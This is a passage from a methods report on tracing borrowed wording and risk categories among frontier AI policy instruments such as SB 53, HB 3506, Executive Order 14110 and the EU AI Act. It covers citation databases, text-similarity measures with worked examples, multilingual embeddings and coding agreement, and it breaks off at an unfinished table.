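Overton's growth can also distort trends. Murat and colleagues found that policy references were more common in recent documents, and suggest this is because a larger database gives the software more documents to match. A rise in detected citations between AI policies could therefore reflect better coverage as well as more borrowing.

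Overton's *Search for policy to policy citations* explains that the company uses "policy documents" to mean everything in its index, including scientific and technical reports aimed at policymakers. Its policy-to-policy citations therefore cover more than laws citing laws, and a researcher interested in legal instruments has to filter the results by document type.

### What studies of policy citations have found

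The broadest of these studies, *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026), used Overton to collect 1,243,768 government documents published between 2000 and 2024, each with at least one detected reference. They contained about 2.8 million citations to other policy documents and 8.7 million to research. Just over half of the documents cited only policy sources, and the rest were split evenly between those that cited only research and those that cited both.

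African governments took 13.2% of their policy references from their own countries, compared with 73% for a United Nations grouping of mainly Western European countries, with the United States counted separately. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger also gave each country an H-index, the largest number n such that n of its policy documents each had at least n foreign citations. The United States came first with 44, followed by the United Kingdom with 32. Foreign governments cited no documents from 30 of the countries.

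Part of this imbalance comes from the data. Wealthy governments publish more of their documents online, and Overton is more likely to pick up a document if those already in its index cite it. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger acknowledge both problems and say they do not try to measure the effect of evidence on policy.

In their results, American documents attract many foreign citations across policy areas, so a high citation count for Executive Order 14110 would not show that its risk list was unusually influential. A fairer test would compare the order with other prominent American documents of the same age.

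Studies of AI policy have mostly followed citations from policy documents to research. Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to find AI policy documents and examined the scientific articles they cite. The number of AI policy documents rose substantially after 2018, with the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations in the lead. The cited articles came mainly from prominent journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and the United States was the central producer and funder of the research.

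Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, analysed nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links to research articles. They sorted the routes from research to policy into four types, according to whether the influence was direct or indirect and whether a reinforcing effect was present. They found that intergovernmental organisations were important intermediaries. Research from EU countries mainly served those organisations and the EU, whereas American research supported policymaking at home and abroad.

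The totals average roughly 160 links per document, compared with 1.36 references to research per document across the whole Overton database. Long reports with full bibliographies probably supply a large share of these links. The results may therefore reflect how advisers and international bodies use research more than how legislators write definitions.

Indirect citations matter for risk categories because a legislator who never reads a paper on biological weapons may still rely on an expert report that cites it. Such connections are so common, however, that finding one proves little, and almost any AI paper could appear to have reached policymakers this way. Asatani and colleagues found that intergovernmental organisations had directly cited only 0.71% of the papers published since 2015, while 93.3% had at least an indirect connection through chains of citations. In information science,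 71.2% of papers were within three steps of a policy citation.

Tran and colleagues studied an earlier stage, the evidence that outsiders submit to regulators. They collected 40 federal dockets (public files on proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 agencies. The dockets and a public records request yielded 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed attachments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and other unsuitable files.

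Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted, made up 41.9% of citations to research articles.

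These figures count the evidence that commenters put forward, and agencies may have used little of it. The study's data cleaning also makes it less useful for tracing how policy documents influence one another. Before extracting citations, Tran and colleagues removed links to the executive order or request that a comment was answering. This suited their purpose because nearly every comment in a docket could contain the same link, but a study of how an executive order's language spread would need to keep those links.

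### Statutes that do not name their models

Citation analysis works poorly for frontier AI laws because statutes rarely cite the texts they copy. SB 53's findings name the California Report on Frontier AI Policy but no earlier bill. A network built from SB 53's text would link it to the report but not to SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator. It would also omit Executive Order 14110, although CSIS traces the compute threshold of 10^26 operations to that order.

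Legislators have little reason to cite the documents they borrow from. Naming the source of a definition adds nothing to a statute's legal effect, and naming a vetoed bill could revive the dispute that led to the veto. An expert report is politically safer to cite, particularly if the governor commissioned it.

SB 53 cites the California Report in its findings, which shows that the legislature wanted to connect the law with the working group's advice. The definition of catastrophic risk is in a separate part of the law, so the citation alone doesn't show that the definition came from the report. Testing that would require comparing the definition with the report's wording and with earlier versions of the bill.

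Researchers can fill some of the gaps by adding documents written about a statute. Committee analyses often list related bills, and sponsors' statements and hearing transcripts may identify the law that served as a model. Each of these should enter the network as a separate document. If a committee analyst links SB 53 to SB 1047, the arrow should start from the analysis rather than from SB 53, because an analyst's view of a bill's origins is weaker evidence than a reference by its drafters.

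### Courtesy, self-citation and rejection

Some citations reveal little about where a document's content came from. A *courtesy citation* acknowledges another document without drawing on it, as when a summit declaration welcomes the work of every previous summit. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger note that policymakers may cite evidence symbolically, because their institutions expect it. Long lists of international initiatives in preambles are often courtesy citations, and each entry adds one to the cited document's in-degree.

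Self-citation can inflate the counts further. Tran and colleagues found that 55.8% of the 779 commenters in this part of their analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and that 38 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so self-citation was concentrated in particular organisations more than in any one sector. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities.

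Self-citation is often legitimate, since an organisation may have done the most relevant work, but it cannot show that an idea has spread to anyone else. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger avoided this problem at the country level by counting only foreign citations in their H-index. A study of AI instruments could similarly count how many governments cite a document.

Policymakers also cite views they oppose. Tran and colleagues describe research by Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

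Removing self-citations and citations that reject a document can change which document ranks first in a network. Suppose that in the invented example the same ministry wrote A and B, and that D cites A only to reject it. Without the citations from B and D, A's in-degree falls from 3 to 1, and the only remaining path to A is from C. B's in-degree stays at 2, which makes it the most cited document. Whether to remove D's citation depends on the research question, since a drafter who rejects a document has still reacted to it.

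### The missing network for frontier AI

No published study appears to have mapped the citations among frontier AI instruments. The closest work links AI policy documents to research papers. *MAIR* (2021), an early example, searched 196 AI policy documents for references to 164,105 research papers. It counted a match when a document contained either a paper's identifier or both its title and an author's name. It found 202 links, from 37 of the policy documents to 146 papers. *MAIR* was not designed to detect citations between policy documents, and it predates all the instruments discussed here.

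No one appears to have published an analysis of the references in the International AI Safety Report either, although it would be a natural starting point. The report's team had help checking and formatting its citations, so they should be easier to extract than passing mentions in a statute. Comparing its references with those of the California Report would show how much the two relied on the same research on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

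Citations would still miss some connections between the two reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Elena Cryst and Tino Cuéllar, who both co-wrote the California Report, among its informal reviewers. This fits CSIS's view that overlapping groups of people produced many of the frameworks, but it doesn't show that either person carried a risk category from one report to the other.

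A researcher could build a first citation network of frontier AI instruments by hand, without Overton or a language model. Ten instruments make only 45 pairs, so the researcher could read every document and record each mention of another and its purpose. With so few documents, a list of which documents cite which would be more useful than PageRank scores. The researcher could then look for shared wording in pairs that have similar content but no citation between them.

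## Detecting copied wording: word sequences, edit distance and alignment

Programs that detect shared wording compare two texts and return a score, and some also return the matching passage. The methods differ in how they treat word order and small edits, so two clauses can look closely related by one method but not by another.

One pair of clauses can illustrate all of these methods. HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's bill of February 2025, lists as its first critical risk "the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". The matching item in AGORA's text of California's SB 53 begins with the extra words "Providing expert-level assistance in" and says "creation or release" instead of "creation and release". If "expert-level" counts as one word, the Illinois clause has 12 words and the California clause has 16. The calculations below ignore capital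 letters and punctuation, as programs usually do.

### Overlapping word sequences

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. A program lists a text's three-word sequences by sliding a three-word window along it one word at a time. The Illinois clause contains 10, starting with "the creation and", "creation and release" and "and release of". The California clause contains 14. Seven sequences occur in both, from "release of a" to "or nuclear weapon".

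Princeton University's *Finding near-duplicate documents* sets out two ways to turn such counts into a score. The *Jaccard coefficient* divides the number of shared sequences by the number of different sequences in the two texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 7 / (10 + 14 − 7) = 7/17 = 0.41

*Containment* divides the number of shared sequences by the number of sequences in only one of the texts. The containment of the Illinois clause in the California clause is 7/10, or 0.70.

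Containment works better than the Jaccard coefficient for checking whether a long document contains a short clause. If the Illinois clause reappeared word for word in a 5,000-word bill, its containment in the bill would be 1, but the Jaccard coefficient would be about 0.002.

Both scores depend heavily on n:

| Length of sequence | Illinois | California | Shared | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12 | 15 | 11 | 0.69 |
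| 2 words | 11 | 15 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 3 words | 10 | 14 | 7 | 0.41 |
| 5 words | 8 | 12 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 words | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Longer sequences are better evidence of copying but are easier to miss after editing, because changing a single word alters every sequence that includes it. The longest identical run in this pair is nine words, so a search for ten-word sequences finds nothing. *Detecting and Modeling Local Text Reuse* (Smith, Cordell and colleagues, 2014) reports that sequences of five to seven words worked reasonably well for nineteenth-century newspapers full of scanning errors, while longer sequences worked well for the cleaner text of congressional bills.

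Matching word sequences misses text that has been reworded or reordered. The findings of HB 3506 mention "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons", but that phrase shares no three-word sequence with the weapons clause in the same bill.

### Weighted word counts

*Cosine similarity* ignores word order altogether. A program counts how often each word occurs in each text, treats the two lists of counts as vectors, and measures the angle between them:

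cos(A, B) = Σ a(w)b(w) / (√Σ a(w)² × √Σ b(w)²)

Here a(w) and b(w) are the counts of word w in the two texts. Each of the 12 words in the Illinois clause occurs once. In the California clause, "or" occurs twice and the other 14 words occur once each. The numerator is 12 and the denominator is √12 × √18, so the similarity is 0.82.

Words such as "the" and "of" account for much of that score. The usual correction, called *tf-idf*, multiplies each count by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of texts in a collection and n is the number that contain the word.

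Suppose a collection has 1,000 clauses. The grammatical words ("the", "of", "a", "and", "or", "in") occur in all of them, the five words of the weapons list in 100, and the remaining words in 10. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The similarity falls to 0.72, mainly because the California clause's extra words "providing", "expert-level" and "assistance" now carry heavy weights. "Creation" and "release" contribute 8 of the 13 points in the numerator, and the weapons list contributes the other 5.

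Cosine similarity can detect the link that the three-word sequences missed. The weapons phrase in the findings of HB 3506 and the weapons clause in its definition have an unweighted similarity of 0.40, or 0.56 if the program treats "weapon" and "weapons" as the same word.

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, used cosine scores to measure copying in nearly 400 state bills, but a high score can reflect a common topic as well as borrowed text, because two drafters who write independently about the same subject will share much of their vocabulary. Ignoring word order can also hide a reversal of meaning. "A model evading the control of its developer" and "a developer evading the control of its model" have a cosine similarity of 1.

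### Edit distance

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A program finds it by filling in a grid. The cell D(i, j) holds the distance between the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

The substitution term c is 0 if the two current words are the same and 1 if they differ. The first row and column count up from 0, because turning an empty text into j words takes j insertions.

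Turning the Illinois clause into the California clause takes five edits, of which four insert a word and one substitutes a word. Dividing the five edits by the 16 words in the longer clause and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.69.

*Fuzzy matching* often applies the same calculation to characters, which is useful for variant spellings and conversion errors. HB 3506 has "cyber-attack" where SB 53 has "cyberattack". These differ by one character, but a word-by-word comparison would treat them as two unrelated words. In some extracted texts, 10^26 loses the "^" and becomes "1026", which is also a single edit.

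Small edits can matter a great deal in law. Changing "more than 100 people" to "more than 50 people" replaces one word, as does changing "and" to "or" in the weapons clause. Yet on its face, the Illinois wording, which uses "and", requires both creation and release, while California's "or" requires only one.

Edit distance also compares whole texts. If a 200-word definition contained the entire Illinois clause, the program would still count at least 188 insertions and score the two texts as very different.

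### Local alignment

*Local alignment* solves that problem by finding the best-matching stretch of two texts and ignoring the rest. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published the standard algorithm in 1981 for comparing molecular sequences such as DNA. rOpenSci's *align_local*, a free program that compares texts word by word, by default gives 2 points for a matching word and subtracts 1 for a mismatch or a gap (a word present in only one text).

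The algorithm fills in a grid with this rule:

H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }

H(i, j) is the score of the best alignment that ends at word i of one text and word j of the other, and s is 2 if those words match and −1 if they don't. The first row and column of H contain zeros. The 0 in the rule makes the alignment local by letting a new match start anywhere without a penalty for the unmatched words before it.

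After filling the grid, the program finds the highest score and traces the path back until it reaches a zero. For the two weapons clauses, the path is:

| Illinois | California | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | +2 | 2 |
| creation | creation | +2 | 4 |
| and | or | −1 | 3 |
| release | release | +2 | 5 |
| of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon | the same eight words | +16 | 21 |

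The pair scores 21 out of a possible 24, the score for twelve matching words. California's four opening words do not lower the score. A *global* alignment, which must account for every word in both texts, would subtract 4 points for them and score 17.

Researchers choose the points to suit their material. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, compared state bills word by word, with 3 points for a match, −2 for a mismatch and −3 for a gap. On that scale the pair would score 31 out of 36. The team took these values from an earlier project that had tested different settings on all 13,530 pairs of 165 bills that experts had labelled by hand.

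Linder and colleagues also penalized the first word of a gap more than the words that follow it. They reasoned that someone editing a bill may insert several words at once, so an insertion should matter more than its length. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, did the same when they aligned congressional bills character by character. They subtracted 5 points for opening a gap and 0.5 for each character that extended it.

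Alignment tolerates the edits that drafters commonly make to borrowed text, but it can't match synonyms. It can also miss matches in a rearranged list. Smith and colleagues point out that when two texts share two passages in the opposite order, the algorithm may return only the better match. If one bill lists cyberattack before weapons and another lists weapons first, a researcher could recover both matches by aligning the items separately.

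Raw scores are hard to compare across pairs because they grow with the length of the match. In an example from rOpenSci's documentation, legal texts from New York in 1850 and California in 1851 score 1,035. The weapons clauses score only 21, although they match almost completely. A software manual hosted by the R Project describes a simple adjustment, which is to divide the score by the highest score the shorter text could have earned. For the weapons clauses, this gives 21/24, or 0.88.

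### Searching a large collection

Aligning two clauses is almost instant because the grid has only 12 × 16 = 192 cells. Aligning two reports of 25,000 words each requires 625 million cells. The number of pairs also grows quickly, since a collection of N texts contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

Wilkerson and colleagues had 119,704 bill sections from the Congress of 2009–10, which make about 7.2 billion pairs. They estimated that a standard plagiarism program would need more than 2,000 hours on one small server to compare them all. They built an index showing which sections contained each ten-word sequence, and aligned only the pairs that shared at least five sequences. That left 1.6 million pairs, about 0.02% of the total, and cut the computing time to a couple of hours.

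A filter like this can discard real matches before alignment. The two weapons clauses share no ten-word sequence, so they would not pass the filter if compared on their own. They would pass if the researcher compared the full definitions sections, because both bills define "artificial intelligence model" in the same 41 words, which contain 32 ten-word sequences.

Linder and colleagues thought the ten-word filter was too strict for comparing bills from different states, because a change in format or in the state's name can interrupt a match. For each bill in a collection of about 500,000, they used a search engine to find the 500 most similar bills, then aligned it only with those.

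*MinHash* is the usual shortcut for estimating Jaccard coefficients. It replaces each document with a short list of numbers, called a sketch, in four steps:

1. A hash function assigns a number to every three-word sequence. The numbers are effectively random, but the same sequence always gets the same number.
2. The program keeps only the lowest number from each document.
3. It repeats this with, say, 200 different hash functions, so that each document ends up with 200 numbers.
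4. It compares two sketches position by position. The share of positions that agree is an estimate of the Jaccard coefficient.

The weapons clauses show why this works. Together they contain 17 different sequences, each equally likely to receive the lowest number. The two clauses have the same lowest number only if the sequence with that number is one of the seven they share, which has a probability of 7/17. With 200 hash functions, a researcher would expect about 82 agreements, and the estimate would typically be off by about 0.035.

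The saving is trivial for a 12-word clause but large for long documents. Broder, Glassman and colleagues explained in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997) that a sketch of a few hundred bytes is enough for a document of any length.

Comparing every pair of sketches would still take a long time for millions of documents. *Locality-sensitive hashing* reduces the number of comparisons by dividing each sketch into groups and comparing only documents whose sketches match on every number in at least one group. With b groups of r numbers, a pair with Jaccard coefficient J is compared with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

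If a researcher splits 200 numbers into 40 groups of five, a pair with a coefficient of 0.8 almost always passes, but the weapons clauses have only a 38% chance of passing. With 100 groups of two, the weapons clauses would almost always pass, but so would 63% of pairs with a coefficient of 0.1.

MinHash works best for finding documents that are similar as a whole. Two long bills that share one short clause have a Jaccard coefficient close to zero, so their sketches will rarely match. Smith and colleagues avoided locality-sensitive hashing because finding short passages would have required hashing many overlapping windows of each document. Splitting the bills into clauses beforehand reduces the problem but creates many more texts to compare.

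*Detect Text Reuse and Document Similarity* (Mullen and Li, 2026) is a free package that implements n-grams, MinHash, locality-sensitive hashing and local alignment. For a few dozen AI instruments, a modern computer can align every pair of clauses, which avoids a filtering step that could miss real matches.

### Stock phrases

The scores for the weapons clauses are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because four of the seven shared three-word sequences lie entirely inside "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". That is the standard abbreviation CBRN written out in full, and it is a *stock phrase*, wording so common in a field that two documents can easily share it without any connection.

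Deleting those six words from both clauses changes the scores considerably:

| Measure | Full clauses | Without the stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, three-word sequences | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Containment of Illinois in California | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity, unweighted | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Edit similarity | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Local alignment, share of maximum | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The alignment score falls least because alignment can continue past the change from "and" to "or". But a score of 0.75 on the six remaining words of the Illinois clause means little, since three of the five matches are "the", "of" and "a". The stronger evidence of a connection is that both clauses pair "creation" with "release", which is more distinctive than the list of weapons but still a weak basis for claiming that one copied the other.

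Researchers have several ways to correct for stock phrases. Linder and colleagues reduce the score of any alignment whose vocabulary is common among other alignments:

adjusted score = S × (1 − average cosine similarity to 1,000 random alignments)

If the average similarity were 0.3, a score of 21 would fall to 14.7. This adjustment works well on the procedural language, or *boilerplate*, that appears in bills on every subject, such as "Be it enacted by the Senate and General Assembly". It would probably do little to discount the weapons phrase, because few state bills concern such weapons and the phrase would look rare in a general collection.

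Stramp (2014), in *Understanding State Lawmaking*, found early signs that boilerplate was less of a problem between states than within Congress, because each state has its own drafting customs. Those differences help less here, because the phrase comes from weapons policy and drafters in any state may use it.

A better test uses a *background collection* of documents about the same danger that cannot have borrowed from the AI instruments under study. For the weapons clause, these might be emergency-planning and arms-control laws from before 2023. A phrase that appears often in these laws is weak evidence of copying between AI bills. The researcher could also check whether "creation" and "release" commonly appear together in them. If they do, little evidence remains of a connection between the Illinois and California clauses.

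The background documents need to be older than the instruments, because widespread copying also makes a phrase common. Wilkerson and colleagues ignored ten-word sequences that occurred more than 100 times in their collection, assuming that such common text was unlikely to express a policy idea. In a collection of AI bills, a similar rule could delete a definition because dozens of legislatures had copied it.

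Setting a minimum match length is simpler but cruder. A seven-word minimum would exclude the six-word weapons phrase when it matches alone, but would keep the nine-word run "release of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon", which is mostly the same stock phrase. A ten-word minimum would exclude both, and most other matches between short items in a list of risks.

Wilkerson and colleagues also trained a program on hand-labelled examples to recognise boilerplate. This can pick up patterns that a simple frequency rule misses, but it requires a lot of labelling, and the program can only learn the kinds of boilerplate in the examples.

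### Setting and checking a threshold

A *threshold* is the score above which a researcher treats a pair as a match. Researchers usually choose one by having people label a sample of pairs, then calculating precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real matches) and recall (the share of real matches that are flagged) at different thresholds.

Suppose people label 200 pairs of clauses and judge that 20 involve copied wording. The results might look like this:

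| Jaccard threshold | Pairs flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 55% |

The weapons clauses, at 0.41, would count as a match at the first threshold but not at the second. Duan (2025), in *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective*, recommends a lenient threshold when researchers plan to read each match and a strict one when they plan to analyze the matches statistically. The lenient threshold suits tracing a risk list through a few dozen instruments, because researchers can rule out a false match in a few minutes but may never find a missed one.

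Wilkerson and colleagues studied 3,400 alignments between other bills and the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. Three people sorted the alignments into six categories, including clear matches, boilerplate and junk. The three agreed more than 90% of the time on whether an alignment contained a shared policy idea, and they found one in about 16% of the sample. After removing likely boilerplate, the researchers used the labels to choose a score threshold of 1,046 points. They tested the method repeatedly by training it on 2,900 alignments and checking it on the other 500.

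They report 65% precision and 97.3% recall. But a table by Smith and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, labels the 65% as sensitivity (another word for recall) and the 97.3% as specificity (the share of non-matches that the program correctly rejects). The discussion in both papers treats 97.3% as the recall, but the arithmetic is more consistent with the table.

For a version of the test without the boilerplate filter, the table gives 69.2% sensitivity, 90.9% specificity and 87.4% overall accuracy. These figures are consistent with each other, given that real matches make up 16% of the sample. If the first two were precision and recall, the accuracy would be about 92%. The final method therefore appears to have missed about a third of the shared ideas, while roughly 82% of the alignments it flagged were correct.

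The threshold of 1,046 would also be useless for short clauses. Each matching character scores 2 points, so a pair needs at least 523 matching characters to reach it. The Illinois weapons clause has about 80 characters, including spaces, so even a perfect copy would score only about 160. A study of individual risk categories needs its own threshold and labelled clauses.

Linder and colleagues avoided most of the labelling by using tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by subject. They scored about 490,000 pairs of bills from different states, using cosine similarity and alignment, and tested whether high-scoring pairs were more likely to be in the same table. Overall, 6% of pairs were. They summarised precision and recall across all thresholds in a single number, which was 0.06 for random guessing, 0.15 for cosine similarity and 0.17 for alignment.

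Alignment therefore performed only slightly better than cosine similarity, which takes much less computation. But methods score well on this test by finding bills on the same subject, which cosine similarity does well, and two bills can be in the same table without sharing any wording. A test of copying itself might show a clearer difference between the methods. Alignment scores above 100 gave very high precision but low recall.

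When nobody has labelled a full collection, Duan suggests measuring recall on matches scholars already know about, and precision on a random sample of the program's results. For AI instruments, the known matches could include the passage on "remarkable public and private universities" in California's and New York's findings. The labelled sample should also contain weapons clauses from unrelated laws, to measure how often the program wrongly flags stock phrases as copying.

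### Why the scores give no direction

Jaccard similarity, cosine similarity, edit distance and local alignment can't show which text came first, because swapping the two texts doesn't change the scores. The texts still share the same sequences. In edit distance, each insertion becomes a deletion with the same weight, and in an alignment, each gap moves to the other text.

Containment changes with the direction of comparison only because it divides by the length of a different clause. The containment of the Illinois clause in the California clause is 0.70, and the reverse is 7/14, or 0.50. This difference doesn't mean that California expanded the Illinois text, because the numbers would be the same if Illinois had cut the first four words of the California clause, or if both states had adapted a third document.

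Wilkerson and colleagues faced this problem with laws that had been public as bills for months before they passed. A match with another bill could mean that the law had borrowed from that bill, or that the bill had borrowed from an earlier version of the law. Researchers need dates to add direction to the links in a network of shared text.

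## Matching risk categories across paraphrase and translation

Programs that match words can miss a risk category that one government takes from another, because drafters often translate it or rewrite it for their own legal system. To find such cases, researchers compare the meanings of passages, either by using a language model to measure how similar they are or by having people or a model assign each passage to a category on a fixed list.

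### The same dangers in American, European and Chinese texts

Word matching can fail when a risk category is reworded, even within one language. For example, the loss-of-control phrases in the executive order and SB 53 share only four words, and three of those are "the", "of" and "or".

The European texts for a comparison between jurisdictions are the EU code and recital 110 of the AI Act, which describes the "systemic risks" of general-purpose models. For China, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones, all read in their original languages. The Chinese documents include TC260-003, a standard for generative AI services from a national cybersecurity standards committee.

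| Category | US order, definition of covered models (2023) | EU AI Act, recital 110 (2024) | EU code (2025) | Chinese documents in Siddiqui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CBRN weapons made easier for non-experts | CBRN risks, including lower barriers to making weapons | CBRN attacks or accidents | Chemical or biological weapons, in one 2024 version of a standard |
| Cyberattack | Powerful offensive operations | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Writing malware |
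| Loss of control | Evading human control through deception | Unintended issues of control; models that copy themselves | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | Self-replication and evasion of control, mentioned less than in US documents |

All three categories appear in every column, but the wording matches mainly in the weapons row, where the American and European texts use the stock phrase abbreviated as CBRN. The control row varies most, since the order's definition requires deception and the code's does not.

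The recital's item on control repeats the phrase "unintended issues of control" from the Bletchley Declaration, so a word search would connect the recital to the declaration but not to the order. The recital attributes its list to earlier international approaches without naming them. It also includes bias, disinformation and other dangers that the order's definition leaves out.

The Chinese match is looser. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the committee removed the reference to chemical and biological weapons from a later draft of its standard. A state-linked institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tests models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classifies this under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The American order's criterion is how much easier AI makes it to develop a weapon than it already was using the internet.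 Both governments worry about chemicals, but a model could fail the Chinese test by producing forbidden content that gives a weapon-maker no real help.

Translation adds ambiguity. The Chinese title of TC260-003 is 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, which Siddiqui and colleagues translate as "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". But 安全 (*anquan*) can mean "safety" or "security", and translating it as "security" would make the standard's title match a different set of English documents. Chinese is also written without spaces between words, so a program has to split the text into words before it can count them.

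### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a passage. The model learns from many examples to give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. A researcher can then compare two passages by applying the same cosine formula to their embeddings instead of their word counts.

Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a model gives these invented values to three clauses:

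| Clause | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the first clause |
|---|---|---|
| A model evades human control | (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| People can no longer shut a model down | (0.7, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.99 |
| A model leaks personal data | (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.37 |

The first two clauses score 0.99 although they share only the words "a" and "model".

*Multilingual embeddings* extend the method across languages. Developers commonly train the models that produce them on pairs of translated sentences, so that an English clause and its Chinese equivalent receive similar numbers. The alternative is to translate everything into English first. This makes each match easier for an English reader to check, but the translator must decide before matching how to render words like *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security".

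Embeddings capture subject matter better than legal detail. A clause about attacks *on* AI systems can look very similar to a clause about attacks *by* AI systems, and changing a threshold from 100 deaths to 50 may barely affect the similarity score.

Scores also need a separate threshold for each pair of languages, because translated passages may score lower than paraphrases in the same language. United Nations resolutions, which have official English and Chinese versions, could supply known matches for setting the English-Chinese threshold. The background collection used to test for stock phrases could supply non-matching pairs on the same subject.

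### Coding against a fixed list

Another approach is *coding*, in which a person or a language model reads each passage and records which categories on a fixed list it covers. Unlike with an embedding score, a reader can see which category produced a match and dispute the decision.

Siddiqui and colleagues coded 430 passages using an adapted version of AGORA's categories. Two of them independently graded the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, then settled disagreements by discussion. They chose not to calculate a formal measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how often the two graders initially differed.

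The usual measure for two coders is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected if each had assigned the same number of yeses and noes at random. Suppose two coders check 100 documents for loss of control:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
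|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 documents, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. The expected chance agreement is (0.16 × 0.14) + (0.84 × 0.86) = 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If coder B had answered "no" for every document without reading any, the two coders would still have agreed on 84 documents, but kappa would have been 0. If the category had been common, with each coder marking half the documents, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

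A high kappa shows only that coders apply a list consistently, since two coders who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong category.

### How the length of the list changes the result

Whether two policy documents appear to have converged can depend on how many categories are on the list. The example below compares the weapons and cyber items in the American order with those in the version of the Chinese standard that mentioned chemical and biological weapons. The score is the number of categories that both texts cover, divided by the number that at least one covers.

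| List | Categories in the order | Categories in the standard | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattack combined | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Weapons and cyberattack separate | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber separate | 5 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

If a later version kept malware but dropped both kinds of weapon, its overlap would fall to 0.20 on the finest list but stay at 1.00 on the combined list, where the deletion would not show.

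Siddiqui and colleagues' results show the same effect. They grade the overlap between American and Chinese documents on "dangerous capabilities" as moderate, but the overlap varies by capability. It is quite strong on CBRN weapons, and there is some common ground on cyber capabilities. They found that concern about AI that can persuade people at scale is widespread in the American documents but gets little recognition in the Chinese ones.

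A very detailed list has the opposite problem. If "helping non-experts acquire a biological weapon" and "lowering barriers to biological weapons" were separate categories, a researcher would record a difference in phrasing as a difference in policy. Coders would probably also disagree more often about which category applied. For the catastrophic risks, a sensible minimum is to separate weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, with the kinds of weapon as subcategories.

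### The CSET and MIT mapping

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the MIT AI Risk Initiative carried out the largest document-classification project of this kind for AI policy. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to classify more than 950 AGORA documents. The list of 24 risks, grouped into seven domains, comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024).

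The model scored every document from 1 to 3 for each risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* defines a 1 as no mention of the risk and a 2 as a brief mention with no specific measures against it. A 3 requires clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph of them.

Before choosing the model, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. All six documents came from American jurisdictions, so the test could not show how well the model would code European or Chinese texts. Six documents were also few for testing rare categories. The model later found the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in only 38 of 684 federal documents. Six documents drawn at random from a collection like that one would have about a 71% chance of including none that mentioned the risk.

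The first results were:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
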